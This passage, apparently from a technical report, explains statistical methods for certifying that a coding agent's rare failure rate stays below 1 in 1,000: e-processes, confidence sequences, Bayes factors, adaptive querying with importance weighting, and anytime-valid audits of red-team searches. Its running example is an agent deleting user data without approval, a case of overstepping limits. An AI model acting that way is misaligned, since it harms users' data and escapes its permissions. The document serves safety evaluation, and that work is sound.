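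### Evidence as winnings from a bet

After n runs with k failures, the likelihood ratio is

evidence = (0.0001 / 0.001)ᵏ × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.1ᵏ × 1.0009ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each clean run multiplies the evidence of safety by about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by ten. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) interprets such a ratio as the money held by a gambler betting against a hypothesis. Here the gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each run, so each dollar becomes about $1.0009 after a clean run and 10 cents after a failure.

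If the agent's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the bet is fair:

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × (0.9999 / 0.999) = 1

If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. At 2 in 1,000, for example, the expected return is about 99.91 cents per dollar. The bet makes no money on average at any unsafe rate, even though the ratio compares only two rates. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the agent is safe.

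An *e-process* is a measure of evidence with this property. It starts at 1 and is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. Ramdas and Wang write in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024) that the term is only a few years old, but the idea goes back to Jean Ville's work in 1939. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses e-processes to test whether a model's risk exceeds a set limit, the same kind of hypothesis as the developer's.

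*Ville's inequality* guarantees that, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, this means that a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. No rule for quitting can make a fair or losing game profitable on average, so a gambler who quits on reaching $20, or after N runs if that comes first, ends with at most $1 on average. Reaching $20 more than 1 time in 20 would push that average above $1. The 1-in-20 limit holds for every N, so it also holds with no limit on the number of runs.

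The developer can therefore check the evidence after every run, stop for any reason and pass the agent if the evidence has reached 20. The developer can also continue after a failure without having planned to. This test avoids the error inflation that comes from repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value. In the 100-look simulation by Patra and Jha, an e-value procedure gave 2.2% false positives.

The developer has to choose each bet before seeing that run's result. After a failure, the developer may switch to a different safe rate for later runs, but may not recalculate earlier bets with it.

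The proof also requires that, if the agent is unsafe, the next run has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, whatever happened in earlier runs. Repeating prompts can violate this condition. Suppose the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000, each prompt gets ten runs, and the beta-binomial model holds with a correlation of 0.1. After nine clean runs on a prompt, the chance of failure on the tenth is only 1 in 2,000. The gambler could then make money on an unsafe agent. Using a new prompt for every run avoids the problem.

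### The price of being able to continue

With no failures, the evidence reaches 20 after 3,327 runs, while the fixed test needs 2,995. Each failure divides the evidence by ten, so it takes about 2,557 more clean runs to make up for each one.

| Failures so far | Total runs needed by the e-process | Runs in a fixed plan allowing that many failures | Chance that an agent at 1 in 10,000 has passed the e-process by then |
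|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | 2,995 | 72% |
| 1 | 5,885 | 4,742 | 90% |
| 2 | 8,443 | 6,294 | 96% |
| 3 | 11,001 | 7,752 | 98% |

A developer who could predict the number of failures would need fewer runs with a fixed plan than with the e-process, because part of the e-process's 5% error allowance must cover agents that pass later. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 3.6% chance of passing by completing its first 3,327 runs without a failure, and the remaining 1.4% covers all later passes. If the developer stops at 5,885 runs, the actual error is 4.5% because part of that 1.4% goes unused.

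In return, a good agent can still pass after an unlucky failure. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 eventually passes, after about 4,470 runs on average, whereas the fixed clean test fails 26% of such agents.

The fixed clean test is an e-process with zero as the safe rate. Each clean run multiplies the evidence by 1/0.999, which takes it to 20 after 2,995 runs, but a single failure reduces it to zero permanently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* proves a lower bound on the number of clean responses that any valid evaluator needs on average, even one that decides adaptively when to stop. For one task attempted once, with a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 and 5% error, the bound is 2,994.2, so sequential testing can't meaningfully reduce the number of clean responses needed for a clean certificate.

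The choice of safe rate doesn't affect the 5% guarantee, but it strongly affects how soon an agent passes. The gambler can also divide the starting dollar among several rates, which Ramdas and colleagues call the *method of mixtures*. The table compares five choices. Its last column shows the result of applying each to the 34 high-severity flags that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks, assuming the tasks were independent.

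| Safe rate that the bets favor | Clean runs needed with no failures | Clean runs needed with one failure | Chance that an agent at 1 in 2,000 ever passes | Evidence from 34 failures in 54,218 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2,995 | cannot pass | 22% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | 5,884 | 51% | below 1 in a trillion |
| Half on 1 in 10,000, half on 1 in 2,000 | 3,884 | 6,276 | 100% | 17 |
| Spread evenly from zero to 1 in 1,000 | 4,512 | 6,850 | 100% | 21 |
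| 1 in 2,000 | 5,987 | 7,373 | 100% | 35 |

Betting on 1 in 10,000 works well for agents with a failure rate near that. If an agent's true rate is above roughly 1 in 2,560, failures reduce the evidence faster than clean runs build it up. GPT-6 Astra's observed rate was about 1 in 1,600, so this bet would have lost almost everything, while a bet on 1 in 2,000 would have ended above 20. A developer with little idea of how good the agent is should probably spread the bets. With the even spread, a clean pass takes about a third more runs than betting on 1 in 10,000 alone, but the evidence from the 34 flags would still have been enough.

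An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 needs many runs to pass under any of these choices, averaging about 19,500 even with the best bet for that rate.

### Upper bounds that hold throughout testing

A developer may want to report an upper bound during testing as well as a verdict. A 95% *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at most a 5% chance that one or more of them miss the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval limits the chance of a miss to 5% only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

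The developer can build one by testing every possible failure rate with its own e-process. The upper bound is the highest rate whose e-process has not yet reached 20. If each bet favors a rate one-tenth of the rate it is testing, the 95% bound is approximately

(3.33 + 2.56k) / n

where k is the number of failures in n runs. After 10,000 clean runs this gives 0.033%, compared with 0.030% from the rule of three. Chang proves that a decision to stop once the entire interval is below a threshold is wrong with probability at most α. At that point, the true rate can be above the threshold only if the sequence has missed it.

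This formula gives a loose bound when there are many failures, settling at more than two and a half times the observed rate. For GPT-6 Astra's 34 flags it gives 0.167%, compared with 0.083% from the exact bound for a fixed number of runs. Spreading each bet evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1 lowers the bound to 0.128%. But with this spread, it takes 12,417 clean runs to get the bound below 1 in 1,000, because most of the money is bet on high rates that clean runs quickly rule out.

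Some confidence sequences are far more expensive. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, samples a model's answers to one question until a sequence shows whether the rate of invalid answers is within a set limit. Its upper bound is based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities:

observed rate + √[ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n)]

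where δ is the permitted error. With δ at 5%, this bound needs about 3.4 million clean runs to get below 1 in 1,000, roughly a thousand times as many as the e-process.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes that vary as much as coin tosses, so its margin shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. When failures are rare, outcomes vary little, and a bound built from the binomial likelihood shrinks as 1/n. For a threshold ten times lower, the binomial bound therefore needs about ten times as many failure-free runs, and Hoeffding's needs about a hundred times as many.

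Mohandas chose the inequality because it needs few assumptions, and tested it with a risk limit of 40% and at most 40 samples per question. The published formula requires 17 clean samples at that limit, but the paper reports an average of only 9.3 samples for its easy questions, so the experiments may have used a narrower bound. Neither the formula nor the experiments support using the method for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

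### When a Bayes factor is an e-process

A *Bayes factor* is a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses. If a hypothesis covers several rates, its likelihood is averaged over a prior. If the unsafe hypothesis is exactly 1 in 1,000, the Bayes factor in favor of safety is an e-process for that rate, whatever prior the developer uses for the safe rates. If that prior covers only rates below 1 in 1,000, the Bayes factor is also an e-process for every higher rate. The even spread in the table is such a Bayes factor. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the prior then only divides the gambler's money and need not describe anyone's beliefs.

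This changes if the developer averages over the unsafe rates too. Suppose the prior is uniform from 0 to 0.001 for safe agents and from 0.001 to 1 for unsafe ones. The Bayes factor then reaches 20 after 19 clean runs. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 completes its first 19 runs without failing 98% of the time.

An unsafe agent drawn at random from that prior would get that far only 4.9% of the time, so the error limit again holds only on average over the prior. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) describes how to guarantee the limit for every unsafe rate by replacing the average with a single representative of the hypothesis, which for the coding agent is the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

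Frequentists and Bayesians can therefore agree on the evidence but use it differently. After 3,327 clean runs, both can calculate that the results are 20 times more probable at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 than at 1 in 1,000. The frequentist passes the agent because this ratio has reached 1/α. The Bayesian combines the ratio with the prior odds, which gives a 95.2% probability that the agent is safe if the odds were even, but only 69% if 90% of candidates are unsafe.

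E-processes also settle part of the dispute over stopping rules. The two developers who saw a single failure on run 3,000 got different p-values because their plans differed. Under the bet on 1 in 10,000, both have evidence of 1.49, and neither passes the agent. So a frequentist can treat the same data alike whatever the plan and still keep the error within 5%. But the developer who planned to stop at the first failure loses a pass that a test designed for that plan would have allowed.

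### Sequential methods for language models

Most of the recent work on evaluating language models this way aims to reduce the cost of measuring average performance. *CELEUS* (June 2026) starts with a fixed pool of test questions and a smaller surrogate model that helps predict the larger model's errors. It then selects answers to grade, favoring those likely to be informative, and corrects for the uneven selection. An e-process for each candidate error rate turns the results into a confidence sequence, and grading stops once the interval is narrow enough.

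*CELEUS* was designed to fix a flaw in an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which used the same data to group the questions and to calculate its intervals. In a simulation with a permitted error of 5%, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, while that of *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time. On three classification benchmarks, *CELEUS* then measured how many graded answers it took to reach an interval 5 percentage points wide:

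| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Standard e-process | *CELEUS* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

These savings would not help the coding agent's developer much, because an interval 5 points wide is 50 times as wide as the range of acceptable failure rates. *CELEUS* also runs the model on the whole pool before grading begins, so it reduces the grading but not the number of runs, which are often the main expense in evaluating an agent.

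Generalizing from the pool to the wider population of questions is a further obstacle. *CELEUS* uses Hoeffding's inequality for this step, which alone adds between 4 and 6 in 1,000 to the upper bound with these pool sizes, even if every answer in the pool is correct. Reducing that addition to 1 in 1,000 would take a pool of about 2.2 million questions. The main experiments don't involve rare failures, though an appendix covers open-ended text generation with prompts designed to test for toxic output.

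In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) also build confidence sequences for a model's average accuracy, using older models' results to choose the questions. They found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than their adaptive rules. If a rule makes some questions very unlikely to be chosen, the corrections for those questions become large, so the bets have to be smaller. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses e-processes to rank models.

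Other methods reduce the number of runs. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that repeatedly propose edited versions of themselves and keep a version only if it scores better. Its method, BranchCert, tests all the candidates and the current program on the same tasks in the same random order. Testing stops when the results are enough to identify a better candidate or conclude that there isn't one. If the budget runs out first, BranchCert returns "undecided".

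In six recorded sequences in which a language model rewrote its own system prompt, BranchCert made every decision correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. A method that allowed for the best and worst possible values of every unread score needed 39.9%. BranchCert's guarantee covers only the tasks in the table, so it doesn't bound the failure rate on new tasks. BranchCert does show how to limit the overall chance of error across repeated decisions, by dividing one error allowance among all the rounds. Testing every new version of the agent at 5% sets no such limit.

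The developer also has to decide whether one bound on the overall rate is enough. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares a single confidence sequence for a whole target distribution with separate sequences for each type of task. If the evaluator draws tasks from the target distribution and needs only the average, the single sequence requires far fewer samples. Separate sequences let the evaluator report on each type and change the mix later, but the evaluator has to divide the permitted error among them.

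For the coding agent, a single e-process needs 3,327 clean runs. If the developer instead wants a bound below 1 in 1,000 for each of ten types of task, with an overall error of 5%, the error allowed for each type is 0.5%. That takes 5,884 clean runs per type, or 58,840 in total.

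## Estimating a rate when earlier results choose the next query

An e-process lets the developer decide when to stop, but the prompts must still come from the target distribution. Evaluators often depart from that distribution on purpose. When a prompt makes the agent fail, they try similar prompts to learn quickly what went wrong. Choosing the next input based on earlier results is called *adaptive querying*.

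Suppose 1% of the coding agent's expected traffic consists of requests to free up storage. The agent deletes data without approval in 5% of runs on these requests and never on others. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000, which meets the requirement of fewer than 1 in 1,000.

An evaluator draws prompts from the traffic until the agent fails, which takes 2,000 runs on average, and notices that the failure came from a storage prompt. Before each of the next 3,000 runs, the evaluator tosses a coin to choose between a storage prompt and another kind. About 1,500 runs use storage prompts, and about 75 of those fail. These failures make up 2.5% of the 3,000 runs, which is fifty times the true rate of 0.05%.

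### The pooled count gives the wrong rate

For 75 failures in 3,000 runs, the exact binomial method gives a 95% interval from 2.0% to 3.1%. The agent therefore fails every pre-specified test described earlier, even though it meets the requirement. The interval is calculated correctly, but for a population in which half of all prompts ask for more storage.

Choosing queries based on earlier results can also make the failure rate look too low. Suppose the agent failed on half of the storage prompts, so its true rate was 5 in 1,000, five times the limit. An evaluator who treated storage prompts as "already covered" after the first failure and switched to other prompts would see 3,000 runs without a failure. A test that requires zero failures in those runs would pass this unsafe agent every time, whatever the test's nominal error rate.

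A Bayesian who pools the runs has the same problem. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(76, 2926). Its mean is 2.5%, which is fifty times too high, and almost none of its probability lies below 1 in 1,000. Ten times as many runs would narrow the 95% credible interval around the same wrong rate, from 2.0–3.1% to 2.3–2.7%.

### When a Bayesian can ignore how the queries were chosen

Bayesian analysis often needs no correction for adaptive querying, for the same reason that it often needs none for the stopping rule. The probability of the whole log is a product with two factors for each run:

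P(log | rates) = product over runs of P(query | earlier log) × P(result | query, rates)

If the evaluator chooses each query using only the recorded data and perhaps a coin toss, the first factor does not depend on the unknown failure rates, so it cancels when the evaluator normalizes the posterior.

The second factor must also be right. The pooled model uses the same failure probability for every run, whatever the prompt. That is reasonable for prompts drawn at random from the traffic, but it is wrong once the evaluator selects storage prompts because they fail more often. A Bayesian can ignore the selection only if two conditions hold:

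- The choice of each query depends only on recorded data, apart from randomness unrelated to the failure rates.
- The model includes the features of the prompts that drove the choice.

In the example, the relevant feature is whether a prompt asks for more storage. A *stratified* model gives each kind of prompt its own failure rate and then combines the rates in the proportions of the target distribution. With uniform priors, the posteriors are

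- storage prompts: Beta(76, 1426)
- other prompts: Beta(1, 1501)
- overall rate: p = 0.01 × storage rate + 0.99 × other rate

The evaluator can estimate the 1% share by labeling a sample of traffic, without running the agent. The table compares the two models, treating that share as known and using the expected number of failures.

| Model | Runs | Failures | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit | Probability that the agent is safe |
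|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3,000 | 75 | 2.5% | 3.0% | almost 0 |
| Pooled | 30,000 | 750 | 2.5% | 2.7% | almost 0 |
| Stratified | 3,000 | 75 | 0.12% | 0.25% | 53% |
| Stratified | 30,000 | 750 | 0.057% | 0.070% | over 99.9% |

The stratified posterior approaches the true rate of 0.05% as runs accumulate, but it is still wide after 3,000 runs. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the non-storage prompts, which make up 99% of the traffic. The evaluator has only 1,500 runs on them, all without a failure, which puts an upper limit of about 0.2% on their failure rate. The evaluator concentrated on the storage prompts, which gave a good estimate of their failure rate but less evidence about the other prompts.

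The stratified model also gives a wrong estimate if it omits a feature that affected the evaluator's choice of prompts. Suppose a tenth of storage prompts mention a deadline, and the agent fails on half of those and on no others. The failure rate for storage prompts is then 5%. But if the evaluator favors prompts that resemble the first failure, half of the storage runs might mention a deadline, and 25% would fail. A model that records only "storage" or "other" would estimate the storage prompts' contribution to the overall rate at 0.25%, which is five times the true value and well above the limit.

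Choosing prompts based on unrecorded information causes a similar problem. An evaluator might read the agent's transcripts and choose prompts on which the agent nearly deleted something. If the log contains only the kind of prompt and a pass or fail, the statistical model omits evidence that influenced the choice.

### Weighting by the selection probability

A frequentist can correct for adaptive querying without a model of the failure rates, provided the evaluator records the probability of each selection. Each result then gets a weight:

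weight = probability under the target distribution / probability under the sampling rule

This is importance sampling, which an earlier section applied to a model's responses, now applied to the choice of prompts. Storage prompts make up 1% of the traffic and half of the runs, so their weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weight for other prompts is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs:

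75 × 0.02 / 3,000 = 0.0005

This is the true rate, and the estimate is also correct on average when the number of failures varies. Let t(s) be the share of prompts of kind s in the target distribution, q(s) the probability that the evaluator selects that kind for the next run, and r(s) its failure rate. The expected weighted result of that run is

Σ q(s) × [t(s)/q(s)] × r(s) = Σ t(s) × r(s) = p

The selection probability q cancels out regardless of what happened in earlier runs. The evaluator can therefore change q after every result, as long as they set each q before the run it applies to and keep it above zero for every kind of prompt that can fail.

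After 3,000 runs, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.57 in 10,000, compared with 4.1 in 10,000 for ordinary sampling from the traffic. Ordinary sampling would need about 154,000 runs to reach the same standard error.

That comparison depends on the other prompts never failing, which the evaluator doesn't know. The usual interval of two standard errors on either side runs from 3.9 to 6.1 in 10,000, and it doesn't account for failures the evaluator might have missed. If the other prompts also failed at a rate of 5 in 10,000, the overall rate would be almost 10 in 10,000. The evaluator would still have a 47% chance of seeing no failures in 1,500 runs on them, and the interval would then be far too low.

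A safer method is to compute an exact bound for each kind of prompt and divide the permitted error between the bounds. Suppose the evaluator plans 3,000 new runs on storage prompts, with a 1% error, and 10,000 on other prompts, with a 4% error. If the other prompts produce no failures, the agent can fail up to 172 storage runs and still pass. An unsafe agent passes at most 5% of the time, while the agent in the example passes about 97% of the time. A fixed test on ordinary traffic needs about 19,400 runs to give an agent with the same overall rate only an 80% chance of passing. The divided test needs fewer runs because the evaluator knows which prompts produce the failures and what share of the traffic they make up.

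### Very small and unknown probabilities

Weighting works badly if the evaluator almost stops sampling part of the target distribution. Suppose 99% of the 3,000 runs use storage prompts and the other 30 runs each have a weight of 99. If the other prompts fail in 1 of 1,000 runs, the agent's overall failure rate is 1.5 in 1,000, which makes the agent unsafe.

About 97% of such evaluations would have no failures in those 30 runs, and their estimates would be around 0.5 in 1,000, well within the limit. In almost all of the rest, a single failure would add 33 in 1,000 to the estimate. The estimates average exactly to the true rate, but nearly every one is far from it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes this under-coverage problem for importance sampling over responses.

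Weighting cannot account for failures on a kind of prompt that the evaluator never selects. The method also requires known selection probabilities. There may be no such probability to record when a person tries whatever seems promising or an attacking program rewrites its prompts, so these searches need a different kind of claim.

### Mixing in the target distribution

The evaluator can limit the weights by drawing some prompts from the target distribution throughout the evaluation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this method to test explanations of how neural networks work internally. The evaluator changes something inside the network and checks whether a proposed explanation predicts the effect. The sampling rule can concentrate on changes that have already exposed errors, while the inputs still come from a fixed distribution. The same algebra applies when the evaluator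 is choosing prompts rather than internal changes.

With probability 1 − α, the evaluator samples from the target distribution, and with probability α from any adaptive rule:

q = (1 − α) × target distribution + α × adaptive rule

Since q is at least 1 − α times the target probability, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If α is 50%, no weight can exceed 2, however narrow the adaptive rule becomes.

If the weights are bounded, the evaluator can build confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks them. Asiaee gives two versions. The first uses Hoeffding's inequality and multiplies the usual margin by the largest weight. The second divides each weighted result by the largest weight, which puts it between 0 and 1, and then tests each candidate rate by betting against it.

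Hoeffding's version is impractical for rare failures. With α at 50%, it would need about 350 million runs to show that the coding agent meets its requirement. Betting needs far fewer, though the number depends on how many runs the evaluator directs toward storage prompts. The table gives the average number of runs until the evidence of safety reaches 20, using the best constant bet for the agent in the example.

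| Runs directed to storage prompts (α) | Largest weight | Average runs until the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 19,500 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 12,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 60,000 |

A small shift toward the storage prompts reduces the number of runs needed by almost two-thirds, but a large shift triples it, because few runs are left to show that the other prompts are safe. The bets in the last three rows also stake nearly everything on those prompts, so a single failure there would divide the evidence by more than 1,000. Asiaee's experiments limit bets to about half this size, which would roughly double the figures in those rows.

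Asiaee found that adaptive sampling usually made certification slower. In one experiment, a compressed version of a network that recognizes handwritten digits agreed with the original in about 92% of tests, and the aim was to certify agreement of at least 90%. The median number of tests was 1,217 with ordinary sampling, 1,708 with a fixed rule that favored influential parts of the network, and 3,800 with a rule that learned from earlier disagreements. A second experiment tested a different compression under more drastic internal changes, and the two networks agreed only about 55% of the time. Showing that agreement was below 70% took 88 tests with ordinary sampling, 201 with the fixed rule, and 118 with the rule that learned from disagreements.

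Each median comes from only five repetitions, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Disagreements were also common in these experiments, which probably left less to gain from looking for them. In a separate check with 500 repetitions, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value every time under adaptive sampling. With ordinary sampling, they contained it 96.6% of the time when the evaluator checked after every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value.

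### Choosing queries to save runs

Adaptive querying helps most when failures are concentrated in a small, recognizable part of the target distribution. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found this pattern when they turned nine school-level math word problems into templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On one template, 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

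Kim and colleagues first sample every version of a template with equal probability. They then raise the probability of the names and numbers that appeared in failures, sample again and repeat. The final estimate weights each failure according to its selection probability, and they limit the weights by keeping some of the original distribution in the sampling rule. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many model responses for the same precision. For another model and template, it needed 3.7 to 16.4 times as many. This ratio grew as they took a majority vote over more answers, which removed random errors and left the systematic ones.

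Kim and colleagues could measure differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one template, the estimated failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although both were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the method has to find some failures before it can learn where they are, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures. They also knew the target distribution exactly because they had generated it, whereas a developer has to estimate the distribution of deployment traffic.

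*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive querying to answer a different question, namely how many prompts in a fixed set have a probability of some behavior above a threshold. Each prompt's probability has its own beta posterior. At every step, the method calculates which prompt's next response should most reduce the uncertainty about the count, and runs that prompt.

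They don't correct for this selection, and they don't need to because both conditions for ignoring it hold. Each choice depends only on the recorded results and random draws, and the model has a separate rate for every prompt. Pooling the responses would break the second condition. On the refusal test described below, the method chose two of the 100 prompts so often that the researchers prepared 300 responses for each instead of the usual 100. A plain average of the responses would give those two prompts far too much weight.

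The number of responses the method saves depends on how much the prompts differ. Longjohn and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, and estimated the number of prompts on which a judge would prefer the first model's answer at least 75% of the time. With adaptive selection, the estimate was fairly stable after an average of 35 responses per prompt, or 2,800 in total. When they cycled through the prompts in order, the estimate was still falling after 50 responses per prompt, or 4,000 in total.

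In the second test, the task was to count how many of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench the model would refuse more than 95% of the time. Adaptive selection had no significant advantage there. The model refused most requests consistently, so every method had to use most of its runs to confirm that those refusal rates were high enough. A safety evaluation with few failures is more like this case than the first. The results apply only to the fixed set of prompts, so they don't bound the failure rate on new ones.

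Hsu and Shekhar choose questions using predictions from older models' results, as described earlier. One of their estimates combines those predictions with a weighted correction. If the new model's predicted chance of answering question i correctly is p̂ᵢ, each run gives

average prediction + (result − p̂ᵢ) / (N × qᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, qᵢ is the probability of choosing question i, and the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average. Good predictions leave less to correct, so the evaluator needs fewer runs.

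The evaluator must make smaller bets when some selection probabilities are very small. If a selection rule spreads only 5% of its probability evenly over the questions, the bets may have to be between a twentieth and a tenth of the size allowed under uniform sampling.

Hsu and Shekhar tested four selection rules on 500 questions with five simulated models, whose average accuracy ranged from 16% to 94%. No rule was best in every case, and uniform sampling with the betting method was competitive in all five. Each case had only 16 repetitions, and the target intervals were 5 to 15 percentage points wide, so the experiments do not show whether the selection rules would help measure a failure rate near 1 in 1,000. For a developer, uniform sampling is a sensible baseline that any adaptive rule should have to beat.

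### Why averages within a group can also be wrong

In the storage example, the pooled average was wrong because the mix of prompts changed. The average for storage prompts alone was still correct because the evaluator used a coin toss for every new run. If the evaluator instead keeps adjusting the mix based on each group's results so far, even the averages within groups can be biased.

A small case shows how. Suppose two kinds of prompts each fail 5% of the time. The evaluator runs one of each, then gives the third run to whichever kind failed. If both or neither failed, the third run goes to the first kind. There are three possibilities for the second kind:

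- It doesn't fail (95%). It gets no further runs, and its observed rate is 0%.
- It fails and the first kind doesn't (4.75%). It gets another run, which brings its observed rate to 52.5% on average.
- Both kinds fail (0.25%). It gets no further runs, and its observed rate is 100%.

The average observed rate is 2.7%, a little over half the true rate. A group that starts with a failure gets more runs, which usually lower its observed rate, but a group that starts without one gets no more runs, so its observed rate stays at zero.

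*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. If a sampling rule favors options with higher averages so far, and another natural condition holds, each option's sample average is either biased downward or unbiased. The result covers several standard methods for *multi-armed bandit* problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options while learning how good each one is. An evaluator looking for failures favors groups with higher observed failure rates, so those rates are biased downward. If the evaluator instead avoids groups with failures, the rates are biased upward.

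This bias is a frequentist property. It doesn't invalidate a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each kind of prompt, because the choice of each query depends only on recorded results. As with optional stopping, the posterior is calibrated only on average over its prior.

Weighting is not always possible. In the three-run example, the evaluator chooses the third prompt with certainty, so one kind of prompt has no chance of selection. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) notes that common designs have this problem, including those that test all options for a while and then use only the leader. Confidence sequences can handle such designs, but they are often wide because they protect against every possible sampling rule.

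Cho and colleagues instead simulate the actual rule many times for each candidate value and keep the values compatible with the observed average. This made intervals up to 50% narrower in their experiments. But the error guarantee holds only as the sample grows large, so it offers little assurance when an evaluation contains few failures.

Researchers do not routinely check for biased estimates or poor interval coverage. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies. Where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies calculated statistical power, but only 8 of 35 measured the bias of their estimates and 5 of 12 measured the coverage of their intervals. A developer can avoid the bias by using the adaptive runs only to decide which groups to test, then estimating each group's failure rate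 from a new batch whose size is fixed in advance.

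## What an adaptive search for failures can establish

A *red team*, a group that tries to make a system fail, usually follows hunches, so it has no recorded selection probabilities for weighting its results.

Suppose a red team runs the coding agent 200 times and the agent deletes data without approval in 12 runs, all on requests that mention a full disk. Suppose also that the agent fails on 20% of such requests in ordinary traffic and never on others. The overall failure rate is then 2 in 1,000 if full-disk requests make up 1% of traffic, which makes the agent unsafe, but 2 in 100,000 if they make up 0.01%, which easily meets the requirement. The red team chose its prompts without regard to how common they are, so its log is equally probable in both cases. No estimator can recover the overall rate from this log, and a Bayesian's posterior for the share of full-disk requests is the same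 as the prior.

Labeling a sample of traffic would give that share, but the team also chose the wording of each request, so the failure rate on its full-disk requests may differ from the rate on those that users write.

Several developers and researchers give this warning about their own results. OpenAI says that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". *CART* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, says that the share of tests spent on a category "is not an estimate of real-world prevalence". Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", an example showing that a system can fail. A search can also test some broader claims, as long as they are not about the average.

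### Two hypotheses about groups of inputs

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace the average with claims about groups of inputs. They set up two hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** every group that makes up at least a stated share of inputs has an average accuracy at or above a threshold.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a budget of m graded answers, the search will reach groups below the threshold and will choose only such groups from then on.

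Rejecting the first means that the system has a failing group. Rejecting the second means that the system passes this particular audit.

In each round, the auditor chooses a group in the light of earlier results, draws an input from it at random and grades the answer. The grade updates an e-process, the running measure of evidence described earlier as a gambler's winnings. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the gambler bets that the chosen groups have 60%. The evidence against the model's hypothesis changes as follows:

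- a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67
- a correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71

If the auditor has found a group with 60% accuracy, the evidence reaches 20 after about 19 answers on average. If the hypothesis being tested is true, every group the auditor could choose has at least 85% accuracy, so every bet is fair or loses money on average. The 5% error limit therefore holds however the auditor chooses the groups and whenever they stop.

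The random draw within the group is essential. Suppose a group has 90% accuracy and the auditor can recognize the 10% of inputs that cause errors. By picking four of those inputs, the auditor would raise the evidence to about 51 and wrongly reject the hypothesis. A red team that writes its own prompts has a related problem. Zhou and colleagues say that the red team's conclusions apply to the distribution the prompts came from, and that a failing group found this way may be rarer in real use than the stated share.

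They also improve the bets. One version estimates the likely accuracy from earlier answers instead of fixing it at a figure such as 60%. Another splits the starting money among bets that begin at different rounds, because a search may need time to find a failing group.

### Why a pass has to wait for the budget

For the auditor's hypothesis, the gambler bets on high accuracy, starting at answer m. If the bet is on 95% accuracy, a correct answer multiplies the evidence by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and a wrong one divides it by three. With a budget of 40, the system can pass no earlier than answer 66, after 27 correct answers in a row. Each wrong answer means the system needs about ten more correct ones to pass.

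Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before answer m. Two searches can choose the same groups up to answer m − 1, after which one finds a failing group and stays with it, while the other never finds one. Their results have the same distribution until then, so any test is equally likely to pass the system before answer m in both cases. Limiting the chance of a wrong pass to 5% therefore also limits the chance of a correct pass before answer m to 5%.

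The auditor can run both tests at 5% without raising the overall chance of a wrong rejection above 5%. If no group is failing, the search can't find one, so the two hypotheses can't both be true and at most one rejection can be wrong.

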